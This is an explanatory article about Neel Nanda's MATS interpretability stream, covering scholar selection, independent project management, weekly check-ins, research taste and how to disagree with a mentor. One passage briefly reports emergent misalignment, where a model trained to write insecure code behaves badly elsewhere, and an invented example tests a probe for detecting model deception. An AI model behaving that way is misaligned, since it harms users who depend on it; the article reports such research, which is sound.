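# Neel Nanda's expectation that MATS scholars run their own research projects

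## What Nanda asks of his scholars, and why

MATS is a research programme for people entering AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Each participant works full-time on a research project with a mentor, an experienced researcher, for about three months, and often continues for several more. Participants are called scholars, although MATS itself recently switched to "fellows". MATS planned its summer 2026 round to be its largest so far, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors, and moved to three rounds a year in 2026. Scholars in the round that begins in January 2027 receive $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget, according to MATS.

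Each mentor or group of mentors in MATS runs a stream, which has its own selection process and working rules. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, runs one of these streams. Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses a model's internals to understand how it works. Scholars in his stream might study how to detect deception in a model, or why a model took an action that seemed alarming. According to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's page on his stream, he has worked with about 60 scholars so far. He expects them to run their projects without day-to-day management and to come to him for judgement and advice.

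### From application to paper

Applicants start working independently before Nanda has met them. In the round that opened in August 2025, he asked each candidate to choose a problem in mechanistic interpretability, work on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and send him a write-up of what they had learned. He allowed up to two more hours for an executive summary and did not count general study beforehand towards the limit. Candidates without a problem of their own could take one from a long list he supplied. He wrote that his ideal application is "one that teaches me something new", a standard usually applied to researchers rather than students.

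He also let candidates use any tools they liked, including language models, because he wanted to see how they would do as researchers with the tools they would really have. MATS, by contrast, generally bars applicants from using language models for any part of an application unless a particular form or test permits it.

About 32 people reach the exploration phase, which is paid, online and five weeks long. The first three weeks are part time and have no set timetable. Scholars teach themselves what they think they lack, read papers, go to talks and try projects of a few days with other scholars. The last two weeks are a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda then picks about eight people for the research phase, based largely on the sprint. This phase is twelve weeks long, full time and in person, and each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets each pair for a weekly 90-minute check-in and answers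 some questions by Slack message. Many scholars stay another three to twelve months to finish the paper, and some write a second.

For the next round, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) listed the same 32 and 8 places and the same five and twelve weeks, with a research phase from 1 June to 21 August 2026. The design dates back to at least the winter of 2023–24, when, according to MATS, Nanda's scholars went through a month-long remote curriculum that ended in a sprint, which informed the decision on who continued. Scholars in other streams had a series of strategy discussions instead.

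### What he has said he expects

Nanda stated this expectation several times in the summer of 2025. In August he told applicants to "expect unstructured, self-driven learning". He explained that in the exploration phase "there's one of me and 30+ of you", so what scholars gain depends on the effort they put in, and they have to decide for themselves how to spend their time. He added that this suits some people very well and others poorly.

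Nanda passed on what earlier scholars had told him about working with him. They found him good at generating ideas, at motivating them and at red-teaming, which means attacking an idea to find its weak points. By his summary, they also said that he expects "people to be able to work independently" and "can be fairly blunt with feedback". A month earlier, he had said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, "I try to select for people who can do fairly well autonomously".

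Nanda applies "unstructured" and "self-driven" specifically to the exploration phase, when he has some thirty people to look after, and "independently" to the later collaboration. He doesn't say in any of these statements who sets the agenda for check-ins or who has the last word when he and a scholar disagree, so scholars have to work that out from the arrangement itself.

MATS tells scholars in all streams that they will develop their research direction together with their mentor, "with increasing independence throughout the program". Nanda is more demanding. He wants a good deal of independence on the first day, and his admissions process is designed mainly to find applicants who have it.

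### Skills that are slow to learn and quick to use

Nanda says he enjoys supervising people, yet he spends little time supervising each one. He explains this by pointing out that some research skills take much longer to learn than others, and some take much longer to use.

Coding and running experiments fill most of a researcher's week. They are also comparatively quick to learn, because feedback comes fast. People can usually tell within minutes or hours whether their code worked. Learning the field's concepts is nearly as quick, since a learner can often clear up a confusion the same day by reading a paper or asking somebody.

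Research taste is a researcher's judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Nanda uses the term for every decision in a project that has no obvious right answer, though people often use it only for the choice of project. Such decisions include whether an odd result is a discovery or noise, whether an experiment will separate two explanations, and whether the evidence is good enough to move on. Researchers learn this judgement slowly because feedback on it is slow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda estimated that feedback takes days to weeks for the design of an experiment, weeks or perhaps months for the choice of a direction within a project, and months for the choice of the project. He compares the learner to a neural network in training. Good intuitions need a lot of data, and a person who waits months for each data point collects very few.

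Research taste takes a long time to develop but hardly any time to use. Somebody who has watched dozens of projects succeed and fail can listen to a plan for ten minutes and say what is likely to go wrong with it. Most scholars can learn to code, but a mentor can't do their coding for them in an hour and a half a week. ("I can't write the code for them," Nanda said in the interview.) The scholars therefore do the time-consuming work themselves, while the mentor supplies the judgement they have not yet had time to develop.

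Nanda describes his part as "to lend you my research taste and bootstrap your own". A mentor can help scholars develop taste faster because, when they propose one experiment and the mentor prefers another, they learn something about the decision that week instead of waiting months for the project to succeed or fail. Nanda recommends guessing the mentor's answer before asking for it, then working out why the guess was wrong. Scholars who only carry out instructions never make these guesses, which is a reason to leave decisions with them even if Nanda had time to make the decisions himself.

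### What the mentor adds

Nanda lists three kinds of help. The first is strategy: choosing a good problem, ranking several promising directions, and knowing when to drop or change one that isn't working. The second is experimental design, which includes thinking of other explanations for a result and judging when the evidence supports the claim. The third is knowledge of the field, which lets him point a pair to a paper or technique they have missed, before they spend a month reinventing it.

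Nanda (2025) writes in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* that pressing scholars to change direction is one of the most valuable things he does for them. This should fall to an outsider because the pair has put weeks into the idea, and new researchers, in his experience, often start out far too attached to flawed ideas. If a conversation gets two full-time people out of a dead end three weeks earlier than they would have left it on their own, it has saved about 240 hours of work.

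Nanda still does some managing. In August 2025 he wrote that certain scholars benefit a lot from treating him as "a de-facto light-touch manager", a source of validation, accountability and clarity. A fixed weekly meeting itself provides some of this, because the pair will want something to show each time they meet. Nanda recalls being surprised, when he began supervising, by how much difference a weekly check-in could make.

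Scholars can also get some ordinary management from the research managers MATS employs, who help them plan, get unstuck and prepare for meetings with their mentor. MATS says every scholar works with this team, often through regular check-ins and feedback on research plans. Research managers meet most scholars and mentors weekly. They can keep a project moving, but the pair and Nanda still have to judge whether it is the right one.

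### Eighteen hours in 960

Nanda could hardly run the projects himself in the time he spends with each pair of scholars. Twelve weekly check-ins of an hour and a half come to 18 hours. MATS requires 40 hours a week from each scholar, so the pair works 960 hours over the same twelve weeks, and his time is about 1.9% of theirs. This excludes Slack messages and any time he spends on drafts, but even if those doubled his time, it would stay below 4% of theirs.

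Supervising four pairs takes Nanda six hours a week, which he described to 80,000 Hours as about one evening. The load is often heavier because he takes on another eight scholars roughly every six months and, he admits, is bad at getting the earlier ones to move on. In July 2025 he had about 16 scholars. Full check-ins with eight pairs would take twelve hours a week, and he was also leading a team of about eight people at Google DeepMind.

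If Nanda managed his scholars closely, spending one hour checking for every ten hours they worked, each pair would need eight hours of his week. Four pairs would take 32 hours and eight pairs 64. He could do that for one pair, perhaps two, and would have no room in his stream for the other scholars. He can supervise many people only if he supervises them lightly, and he clearly thinks that trade-off is worthwhile. He told the interviewer that he can have far more impact by making ten or twenty other researchers better.

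The scheme only works with people who can keep going between meetings, and his selection process tests for this. The application tests whether someone can make progress alone on a vague problem in 20 hours. The sprint tests the same ability over two weeks, with a partner. By the start of the research phase, each scholar has finished and written up at least two small projects with little supervision. Experience matters less than one might expect. Five of his eight scholars in the mid-2025 cohort had done hardly any mechanistic interpretability before.

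Nanda wants scholars who already do "decently" at prioritising and at research taste, which is in some tension with his offer to lend them those skills. The amount of work they do without him largely explains this. A pair puts in around 80 hours between check-ins and has to settle many small questions in that time. He can lend his judgement on the large decisions, but the scholars' own has to be good enough for the rest.

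One risk of this arrangement is that bugs can go unnoticed. "I often don't even read the code my scholars are writing," Nanda said in the interview, adding that he just hopes it is not full of bugs. He also pointed out that a mistake in machine learning code often produces no error message, and the model merely performs badly. A faulty plot can therefore look like a finding at a check-in, and even a mentor with excellent taste will then be judging something false. The pair is responsible for catching the fault. Nanda warns readers not to trust a paper just because a well-known researcher co-authored it, and is sure that at least one he co-authored in the previous year or two is "substantially false". He does not blame unread code for that, but a mentor who sees only results has fewer chances to notice errors.

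### After the coding agents

This part of Nanda's July 2025 account of where the hours go is now out of date. He could already see the change coming in September 2025, when he said that his scholars from six months earlier had been much better than those from a year earlier, and attributed much of the improvement to better language models. Coding agents, which write and run programs from plain instructions, have since taken over much of the work that used to fill a scholar's week.

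Other researchers have described how this changes which skills matter. In February 2026, Willison (2026), on a blog about software and AI, quoted the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos on the first rough test of a new idea. Papailiopoulos used to put something together by hand or ask a student to run the test, but now a coding agent gives him a first answer with almost no human effort. Anthropic, the AI company where Nanda once worked, wrote more generally in a call for senior researchers that closed in November 2026 that as models get better, AI research depends more on people who can set an agenda and judge which work is worth doing.

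If they are right, scholars now have more reason to borrow a mentor's taste, because taste is a larger part of what a project lacks. The other half of Nanda's reasoning has become weaker. Scholars could safely work alone for most of the week as long as they spent most of it on a skill with fast feedback. A pair with good coding agents gets through more experiments between meetings and reaches the slow, uncertain decisions sooner and more often. Scholars now make more of those decisions themselves, and they have more results to discuss in a check-in that is still 90 minutes long.

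## Running the project, leading the meeting and disagreeing

Nanda's published advice covers most of what a scholar does in a week, but he wrote much of it for people learning research without a mentor, and it goes into far more detail on choosing experiments than on running a meeting. General guides to working with a supervisor cover some of what is missing. The rest comes from what makes sense when two people have 90 minutes to discuss 80 hours of work.

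### Between meetings

In *My Research Process*, a 2025 series of posts, Nanda recommends writing down the goal of the whole project (months), the goal of its current part (weeks), and the result the researcher wants in the next few days. He divides a project into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses about it, and writing up the result. Exploring often takes more than half the project. He thinks junior researchers get stuck there because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a plan, and feel bad about having neither.

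Scholars choose the next experiment themselves. Nanda advises asking how much each option is likely to teach per hour, which usually favors a rough test that takes an afternoon over a conclusive one that takes three weeks. Before any experiment longer than half an hour, he suggests stopping to think of quicker ways to learn the same thing. As rough limits, he says researchers should probably try a different approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously consider dropping the direction after two days. He set those limits in September 2025, and a pair whose coding agents run the same tests much faster should probably shorten them.

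Nanda recommends that scholars log findings as they come in (a Slack channel will do) and keep a separate document for the most interesting ones. Another document lists what they now believe, with the hypothesis, experiment and result for each entry. Noting why an experiment seemed worth running helps them check their judgement later. They should also note whether they made a claim before or after seeing the data, because a prediction that survives a test is much better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards.

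Nanda suggests a longer review once a week. He asks himself what the goal is, what progress he has made, what took the most time, what blocked him, which mistakes he could avoid repeating, what confuses him and what he might be missing. A pair that does this the day before a check-in will have done much of its preparation for the meeting.

The researchers make bigger decisions at the end of a sprint, a block of work lasting one or two weeks. They spend an hour or two reviewing what they learned and what they would do differently, then decide whether to continue or pivot, which means dropping or changing the direction. Nanda's default is to pivot unless the project looks truly promising, whereas most people carry on until something forces them to stop.

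He wrote that rule for learners trying their first ambitious projects, but scholars with a paper to write can't start again every two weeks. Nanda typically tells his scholars to begin writing up a month before a conference deadline. If the deadline falls at the end of the twelve-week research phase, that leaves about eight weeks for research, or four two-week sprints. A pair can probably change direction once or twice in the first half and hardly at all after that. Nanda also warns that people who constantly switch without exploring anything properly learn nothing.

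### Preparing for the check-in

Nanda advises writing a list of questions before each meeting, with a guess at the mentor's answer to each one. He also recommends writing a plan with a time estimate for every step. He would normally spend no more than a few hours on a plan, but makes an exception for people whose mentor gives good feedback, because a plan is a great way to get the mentor's advice.

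The idea that the junior person should run the relationship comes from elsewhere. Growing up in Science's *Mentoring up* (2021), the announcement of a panel discussion for academics, borrows the business term "managing up", which means taking responsibility for informing one's supervisor, asking for their help and using it. It gives mentees an important part in steering the relationship by working out what they need and asking for it, since mentors can't read minds. The University of Utah's *A Mentee Guide for Mentoring Relationships* (2024) also has a section on managing up, and tells mentees they need a strategy and a process to make the most of their mentors.

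*Things That Make Me Enjoy Giving Career Advice* is a post by someone who advises people hoping to work in AI safety. It recommends opening a call by stating one's goals and key uncertainties, and warns against mentioning only the uncertainties that sound rational. The post is mainly about one-off career calls with strangers, but the warning also applies to meetings with a mentor. Two scholars who privately suspect their project is boring should tell their mentor, who may well agree.

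For a weekly check-in, scholars can send a one-page summary the day before, covering what has changed since the last meeting, what they now believe, which decisions are open and what they recommend for each. This format is ordinary good practice, not a rule of Nanda's. People tend to leave out the recommendations, but without them the mentor has no proposals to correct.

The open decisions scholars bring to a meeting should be ones where the mentor's judgement is better than their own. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda offered help with strategy (including whether to pivot), experimental design and the literature, so scholars should bring him questions about those. When it is time to write the paper, they should show him an outline early. Nanda says a bullet-point outline is often the best stage for feedback, and that an engaged mentor can help even sooner, while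 the authors are still deciding on their main claims.

Debugging and routine planning belong outside the meeting with the mentor. A scholar can ask their partner, another scholar or a language model about a crash or a slow training run, and the two partners can plan their own week. But the mentor should hear about any bug that might have produced the main result before giving an opinion on that result. Nanda often doesn't read his scholars' code, so they need their own way of catching such bugs. In 2025 he advised people to rewrite key experiments by hand before publishing if a language model had written most of the code.

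MATS's research managers can help with much of the rest, including deadlines and grant applications, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. They are also useful to rehearse meetings with. A research manager may not know whether an experiment is sound, but can notice that a pair has brought six updates and no question, or that the two scholars want different things from the meeting. Research managers also meet most mentors weekly, so they can find out early if a mentor and a pair have different ideas of what the project is.

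### During and after the meeting

The scholars open the meeting, say which decisions they need to make and keep track of the time. This follows from the general advice on managing up and from the fact that only they know what happened during the week.

Nanda advises people to regularly paraphrase what their mentor has said and ask the mentor to correct any misunderstandings. If a mentor's suggestion or question surprises them, he says they should ask about the reasoning behind it, which may help with many more decisions than the suggestion itself.

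Afterwards the scholars write down what they decided, why, and what would change their minds, and send it to the mentor. In a later post in *My Research Process*, Nanda recommends reviewing a decision once its outcome is known, to find out what worked and why. The written record helps with this because it is hard to review a decision honestly from memory months later.

### Forming a view and testing it

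Scholars can recommend something only if they have a view of their own, and a beginner's view is often wrong. Nanda warns that novices tend to become convinced of a research direction well before they learn to recognise bad ideas. He thinks that chasing an idea that seems certain to be brilliant, and finding out that it isn't, can be a good lesson once or twice. In a twelve-week project, though, that lesson takes up a lot of the available time.

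In Nanda's exercises, scholars first write down their own view, before the mentor speaks. For project ideas, he suggests that they list at least 20, score each out of ten in private, and only then ask the mentor to score them. If the scores differ a lot, the two should talk until they understand why. Scholars who hear the mentor's scores first will drift towards them and never find out what they would have thought on their own.

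Then the scholars look for flaws in the view. They can set a timer for five minutes and list ways it could be false, or write out the best case for it and notice where the argument feels weak. Nanda also suggests imagining an obnoxious sceptic who rejects every piece of evidence. A language model can play the sceptic if the scholars pretend that a friend wrote the argument and wants brutal criticism. He didn't expect much from this in 2025, but models have improved a great deal since. Exciting results need more scrutiny than dull ones because, Nanda points out, most true results aren't exciting, but a fair number of false ones are.

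The last step is an experiment to find out whether a direction is doomed. Nanda looks for something the hypothesis confidently predicts, or an assumption the whole project depends on, and tests it as quickly and roughly as he can.

### Advice in the form of questions

In *Socratic Persuasion* (May 2025), Nanda describes a method for giving advice that the other person can correct. He breaks his argument into one to three key steps, turns each into a question and asks them one at a time. If he is missing a fact, an unexpected answer lets him change course before he has built a whole case on a mistake. The questions needn't be neutral. He might ask a mentee whether they have considered a particular problem, or tell someone he knows well that he thinks the plan will fail, explain why and ask for their thoughts.

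In one of Nanda's fictional cases, a mentee proposes a badly flawed project. Nanda first restates the proposal and asks whether he has understood it, because a new mentee may be too intimidated to correct him if he confidently criticizes something he has misread. He then raises his concern about a particular step, or offers a duller explanation for an exciting result and asks whether it seems plausible.

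In another example, someone on his team wants to do a research project, but he would prefer that they build tools to speed up everybody's work. He asks how many days each would take and how much time the tools would save. He might learn that the tools would improve software the team is about to replace. He might concede, keep arguing, or suggest a short version of the research followed by the tools. He would rather the person be motivated and do the research than feel forced to build the tools.

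A commenter on *Socratic Persuasion* objected that if Nanda questioned them this way, they would suspect a trick to make them think his decision was their own. Nanda replied that his questions make his opinion clear and are simply polite. He agreed that the method works less well without trust, but thought he could earn some by taking objections seriously and changing his mind when they were good.

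He invented the cases himself, so they show only how he intends to behave. Former scholars describe him as fairly blunt, which is some evidence that he doesn't hide his opinions. A scholar should assume that a pointed question from him is probably an objection, and answer it with whatever they know that he doesn't. If they just nod, he has no way of finding out that he is wrong.

### When the mentor wants to drop the direction

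Nanda's pressure on scholars to pivot can conflict with his wish that they run their own projects, because people who feel a project is theirs are likely to defend it even when it is bad.

Nanda's writing supports both disagreeing with a mentor and deferring to one. In *My Research Process* he tells readers to feel free to depart from a plan they have discussed with a mentor. He says mentors usually have better general instincts, but researchers know far more about their own problem and can therefore make a better decision than someone very senior. When he listed research topics he considered played out, he asked readers to treat the list as "nudges and recommendations, not as instructions", and added that he might be wrong. He also thinks that many mentors are not great researchers and may have bad taste. But he says that people who tend to overthink can benefit a lot from deferring to a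 mentor when they are unsure.

Disagreeing can also feel risky. Mentors write references and sometimes hire, so scholars have non-scientific reasons to agree with them.

A workable rule is that the scholars decide, but they have to answer the mentor's objection with a reason or a quick test. The rule isn't Nanda's, though it fits his advice. A good reason is something the mentor didn't know, such as a result they haven't seen or a quirk of the data. Having already worked on the idea for a month doesn't count. A good test takes days, and everyone agrees beforehand what result would settle the matter. If the scholars can offer neither, they should pivot.

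Nanda's expectation that scholars run their own projects would not suit every MATS stream. In the largest group of mentors, which includes researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research, each project has a primary mentor who is the main decision-maker on key milestones. A cybersecurity stream assigns each project's direction and lets scholars choose their tactics. Nanda's scholars would benefit from asking him in the first week which decisions are theirs.

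### An invented example

Two fictional scholars are in week five of the research phase. They have trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to detect when the model is being deceptive. The probe is right on 92% of 500 test conversations. A plain text classifier, which sees only the words, is right on 90%. The day before the check-in they send their mentor a page with both numbers. They write that they believe the probe detects something the words don't reveal, that they aren't sure the gap is real, and that they recommend keeping the probe. They propose this agenda:

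- 10 minutes on the results
- 40 minutes on whether the gap is real
- 25 minutes on the next experiment
- 15 minutes on decisions

Discussing the results takes ten minutes because the mentor has already read them. The scholars then show where the two classifiers disagree. Both are right on 430 conversations and both are wrong on 20. Of the remaining 50, the probe is right on 30 and the text classifier on 20. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 50 tosses split at least that unevenly about one time in five, so the gap could easily be luck.

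The mentor suspects that both classifiers have merely learned a few phrases that are common in the deceptive conversations, and suggests dropping the probe. One scholar restates this as meaning that the mentor thinks the two-point gap between the classifiers is noise, and would keep the probe if a larger sample showed that the gap was real. The mentor replies that even a real gap of that size wouldn't justify the trouble of reading a model's internals. The scholars had been about to propose a larger sample, which wouldn't have addressed this objection.

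The scholars still disagree, because a probe would be most useful for lies that can't be spotted from the text, and their test set contains hardly any of these. The mentor didn't know that. The scholars propose a two-day test. On the first day they will build 400 new conversations in which the same sentence is honest after one prompt and a lie after another, so that stock phrases don't help identify the lies. On the second day they will run both classifiers without retraining them. They will keep the probe only if it leads by at least ten points. The mentor agrees, but wants to add a third method, a language model that reads each conversation and judges whether the speaker is lying. The probe must then beat the better of the other two methods by ten points.

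In the last 15 minutes they write down the test, the pass mark and what they will work on if the probe fails. Two days later the probe scores 74% and the better of the two competing methods scores 71%. This lead is below the pass mark, so the scholars drop the probe. The test has taken them 32 hours of work in total. Without a pass mark they might well have carried on, because the lead had been two points before and an increase to three looks like progress.

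Now suppose the same scholars arrive with the same results and no page. They spend 50 minutes going through their week day by day, including a data-loading bug they fixed on Tuesday. They present the 92% as a success and mention the 90% only after an hour, when the mentor asks what they compared the probe with. The mentor says they should probably drop it. Both scholars think the mentor has overlooked the innocent-looking lies, but time is short and neither wants to argue, so they nod and ask what to do next. The mentor thinks for a moment and names another topic. By the next check-in they have spent 80 hours on it without knowing why the mentor chose it, and nobody has tested whether the probe could catch the lies that mattered.

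## Whom this suits, and what the results show

Nanda's scholars have done very well by the usual measures of a research career. In August 2025 he wrote that over three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 papers by MATS scholars. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at the companies building the most advanced AI, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Halfway through the programme, some of the five newcomers in his mid-2025 cohort had already helped explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

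He is less consistent about how many scholars publish. In the August announcement he wrote that all recent scholars had published their paper at one of the three leading machine learning conferences, but in a footnote he wrote "almost all" and added that many of the 30 papers were too recent to have finished peer review. He counted 15 papers at top conferences by then, so at most half of the 30 had been accepted. Those 15 could still cover most of his scholars, since the two members of a pair normally share first authorship, but the footnote's claim is safer.

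Nanda also reported that the median participant in the exploration phase rated it as worth 1.5 to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have done with the time. In the mid-2025 round, five people who got no further with him found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part. He also helped eight to ten people, possibly including some of those five, write papers based on their sprint projects.

### What else could explain the results

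These results don't show that running their own projects makes scholars do better. Scholars reach the research phase only after two competitive selection rounds, which favor people who can already run a project. Nanda's record would look much the same if he had just picked eight people who would have published under any competent supervisor.

If the mid-2025 exploration phase was about the usual size, he turned down around two dozen people, and at least a third of them wrote a paper anyway. They had his help, so they aren't a proper comparison group, but their papers suggest that a good part of his scholars' success comes from picking able people and giving them a well-chosen field to work in.

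Other MATS alumni make a poor comparison too. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Of the 53 respondents whose most recent round was the sixth or seventh, about 36% reported a paper at a top conference. That is far below Nanda's rate, but MATS also takes people in fields where few people submit to machine learning conferences, and blank answers counted as no. But alumni with successes to report are more likely to answer a survey, which raises the figure. Some of the 53 may also have been Nanda's own scholars.

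The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), but 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A scholar with a reference from Nanda has a good chance of getting an interpretability job regardless of who made the decisions in the project.

In a fair test, one mentor would work with pairs of scholars of similar ability, closely managing the projects of a randomly chosen half and letting the other half run their own. With four pairs in a cohort, Nanda would need years to learn anything from it.

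Former scholars' accounts don't settle the matter either. Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in the winter of 2023–24, now heads model transparency at the AI Security Institute. In a testimonial on *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS's page for prospective applicants, he calls the programme the best way to learn quickly and build a network, but he doesn't say who ran the project. Nanda reports that Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, who already had several strong papers when they came to him, say he added a fair amount of value. This is second-hand, and both later worked for him, but it fits his claim that even capable researchers can draw on a mentor's research taste.

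### Who may struggle

Nanda warns that unstructured learning suits some people poorly, though he doesn't describe them in much detail. He says some find the exploration phase very stressful because it is competitive, and about three in four won't get through. Participants generally cooperate, partly because they need partners for the sprint, but they all know the odds. People with full-time jobs may not have enough time. Most events fall between 5pm and 8pm in Britain, which is late evening or the middle of the night in much of Asia, although Nanda says people can get a lot out of the phase without attending them.

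Nanda, a former mathematician who rather misses proofs, told 80,000 Hours that research requires making decisions on thin evidence, and that some people find this much harder than others. A scholar who wants someone to confirm each step before taking the next will get that confirmation only once a week, and the pair should take dozens of steps in that time.

Scholars who hide their difficulties are probably at greater risk than those who are open about them. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that scholars sometimes hesitate to reveal problems to their mentors, because mentors also help decide who continues in the programme and may advise grantmakers. A mentor who is around every day might notice the problems anyway, but Nanda mostly sees what a pair brings to the check-in.

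That retrospective also includes comments from scholars who wanted more from their mentors. One thought a hands-off mentor was great for intellectual freedom but would have liked the mentor to be more involved in the project, and got enough help only by turning to another scholar and a research manager. Another had two mentors and was unhappy with both arrangements. The first mentor wanted the scholar to code without asking about the larger aim, and the second left the direction so open that the scholar felt mostly alone. The problem seems to have been mismatched expectations, which the scholar admitted noticing too late. The retrospective doesn't identify any of these mentors.

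Nanda's stream probably suits people who have already finished something difficult without supervision, and who ask for help within hours when they get stuck. They don't need to know much about interpretability. People who have only worked on tasks somebody else defined may struggle during the twelve weeks, even if they are excellent engineers.

### PhDs and industry teams

Nanda describes PhDs as having high autonomy and little support. Some students thrive on this, while others are miserable. He thinks PhDs are often better than industry jobs for learning to set a research agenda, because students can do more or less what they want and their supervisors often don't mind. It is therefore fairly common in universities for a junior researcher to run a project. It is less common to put someone new to the field in charge and expect a paper within months.

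Nanda says industry teams often give researchers less autonomy, but they offer more resources, larger projects and better engineering training. Some managers want only an engineer, or someone to work on a fixed agenda. But he thinks individual teams differ from one another more than universities differ from companies, so applicants should pay more attention to who would supervise them. Nanda has no PhD and admits to some bias.

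He also warns that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they have no time for their students. His own stream looks risky by that standard, since he is among the best-known people in his field and called his load of 16 scholars "kind of an issue".

Nanda's scholars don't get unusually little contact by MATS standards, though. Rocket and colleagues found that in the winter of 2023–24, the median scholar reported that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Nanda's 90-minute check-in plus Slack messages is close to that, although two scholars share the check-in, and several current streams schedule only an hour. His scholars do get more responsibility for the decisions between check-ins.

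### How other streams divide the decisions

In the Anthropic stream, a primary mentor makes the main decisions at key milestones. The stream begins with a session where researchers pitch projects, and according to MATS, scholars can pitch ideas too. Scholars then get about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences, and in week two each joins a project under the person who pitched it.

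Nanda himself says that when a mentor suggests ideas, a new researcher can skip the hardest skill, coming up with them, and concentrate on carrying one out. A scholar whose mentor pitched the project can be running useful experiments in the second week, on a question that an experienced researcher has already thought about and wants answered. The result is also more likely to fit into a larger agenda, so somebody will probably build on it. The scholar gets less practice at choosing problems, but can learn that later, perhaps after seeing a few good choices.

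Asymmetric Security, the company that runs the cybersecurity stream, has a different reason to assign the research direction. It responds to real cyberattacks and holds data about them that outsiders can't get. It wants scholars to turn those incidents into benchmarks, or standard tests, for defensive work. Scholars would struggle to choose the best use of data they have never seen, but they can work out how to build a good test once they have it.

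In a stream on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users, the mentor usually proposes several projects and lets scholars choose one or suggest their own. They spend an hour a week going through the scholar's research log, and the mentor also likes daily updates on Slack. With daily updates, a scholar who makes a mistake on Monday may lose a day or two. In Nanda's stream, the mistake could go uncorrected until the next check-in unless the pair notices it or asks for help.

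Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's, now works at Anthropic and has his own MATS stream. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* describes a weekly one-hour group meeting, frequent extra meetings and help with obstacles as they arise. Conmy enjoys being closely involved. He finds it easier to steer a project than to teach somebody to work fast from scratch, so he looks above all for people who already work fast. He gives scholars more of his own judgement than Nanda does. He also plans to interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't take on, so some of them may end up with a more involved mentor.

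Scholars can also have both a lot of freedom and frequent contact with their mentors. In early 2026, one pair supervised by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud spent about five of their twelve weeks exploring and running small tests before settling on a project, and their mentors encouraged them to follow their own ideas. Each week they had a progress meeting of just under an hour, followed by lunch with the whole team. One of the two found these meetings extremely useful but sometimes crushing, because a day's work would turn out to have been hopeless from the start. Exploring for so long left them less than two months for the project itself.

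So a mentor can be available often without taking over the decisions, and applicants should consider a mentor's availability separately from how much the mentor decides. Someone who wants to choose the problem but needs to talk most days would be better off with a mentor like Turner than with Nanda. Some mentors discourage independence. One told applicants who planned to develop their own ideas from scratch that they should probably look elsewhere.

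### Whether to teach managing up

MATS once debated whether scholars should learn to manage their mentors during such a short programme. The question arose from the work of its research managers, who in autumn 2023 began holding compulsory weekly check-ins with each scholar mentored by Ethan Perez. They asked about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and sent him the answers in a weekly report. Perez told MATS that these reports provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

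A commenter suggested that scholars gradually take over the reports. They thought that communicating well with a mentor was one of the most important soft skills in research, and that scholars would learn it by writing their own updates with a research manager's help. Laura Vaughan of MATS agreed that managing up was very important, and said it was a main focus of research managers' own training. But the main phase lasted only ten weeks at the time, and scholars were very short of time to finish a project. If somebody else did the reporting, scholars could spend more time on research skills that were harder to learn elsewhere. Vaughan preferred to cover managing up in a workshop near the end, or to have scholars practice it during the four-month extension, when they worked more independently.

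Vaughan's argument works well for a stream where the mentor makes the main decisions, because a late or muddled report from a scholar does limited damage there. It is weaker for Nanda's stream. A pair that spends two hours a week writing its own update uses 2.5% of its 80 hours, and writing it makes both scholars work out what they believe before they ask for advice. A research manager's report can still reveal problems that a scholar's own can't. One mentor in the winter of 2023–24 said that the research manager's separate meetings brought up small problems and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have caught much later or not at all. Nanda's scholars would do best to write the research update themselves and let the research manager pass on what they find awkward to say.

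MATS's surveys from that winter give some idea of how much mentors and research managers helped, though they cover all streams. Rocket and colleagues report that scholars rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and that 38% considered mentorship the most valuable part of MATS. Half of the others chose their fellow scholars. By their own rating, scholars gained 1.35 points out of 10 in research taste, compared with 1.53 in technical skill and 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. The smaller gain in taste fits Nanda's claim that taste is slow to learn, but people are poor judges of their own taste.

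The median scholar estimated that research management helped them accomplish 10% more and gave them 10 extra productive hours over the ten weeks. These estimates are rough at best, since 10% of ten 40-hour weeks would be 40 hours. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would probably or certainly have stepped in and done the job better.

In the extension that followed, from April to July 2024, MATS found that research management helped more than it had in the main phase. It attributed much of this to mentors being less engaged and scholars having to be more independent. Only 16 to 18 of the 36 scholars answered the surveys, but the finding is plausible. It suggests that Nanda's scholars should use their research manager more than most, especially if they stay on after the research phase, when they share his evenings with a new group of eight.

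### What to ask before choosing a mentor

Applicants should ask any mentor, not only Nanda, who makes which decisions, because "independent" can mean very different things. These questions should get specific answers:

- Who chooses the project, and what happens if I want to change it in week four?
- If we disagree about dropping a direction, who decides?
- How many people will you be supervising at that time, including those in the extension?
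- How quickly do you usually answer a question between meetings?
- Will you read my code, or only my results and drafts?
- What did scholars who had a bad time with you have in common?

The mentor's past scholars can say whether the answers are true. Nanda advised listeners of 80,000 Hours to speak to a supervisor's students somewhere they are likely to be candid, and to ask how much time the supervisor spends with them, what they gain from it and what they would change. An applicant to a stream like his could also ask past scholars about the last time they overruled the mentor, the longest they were stuck before anyone noticed, and what they avoided telling the mentor.

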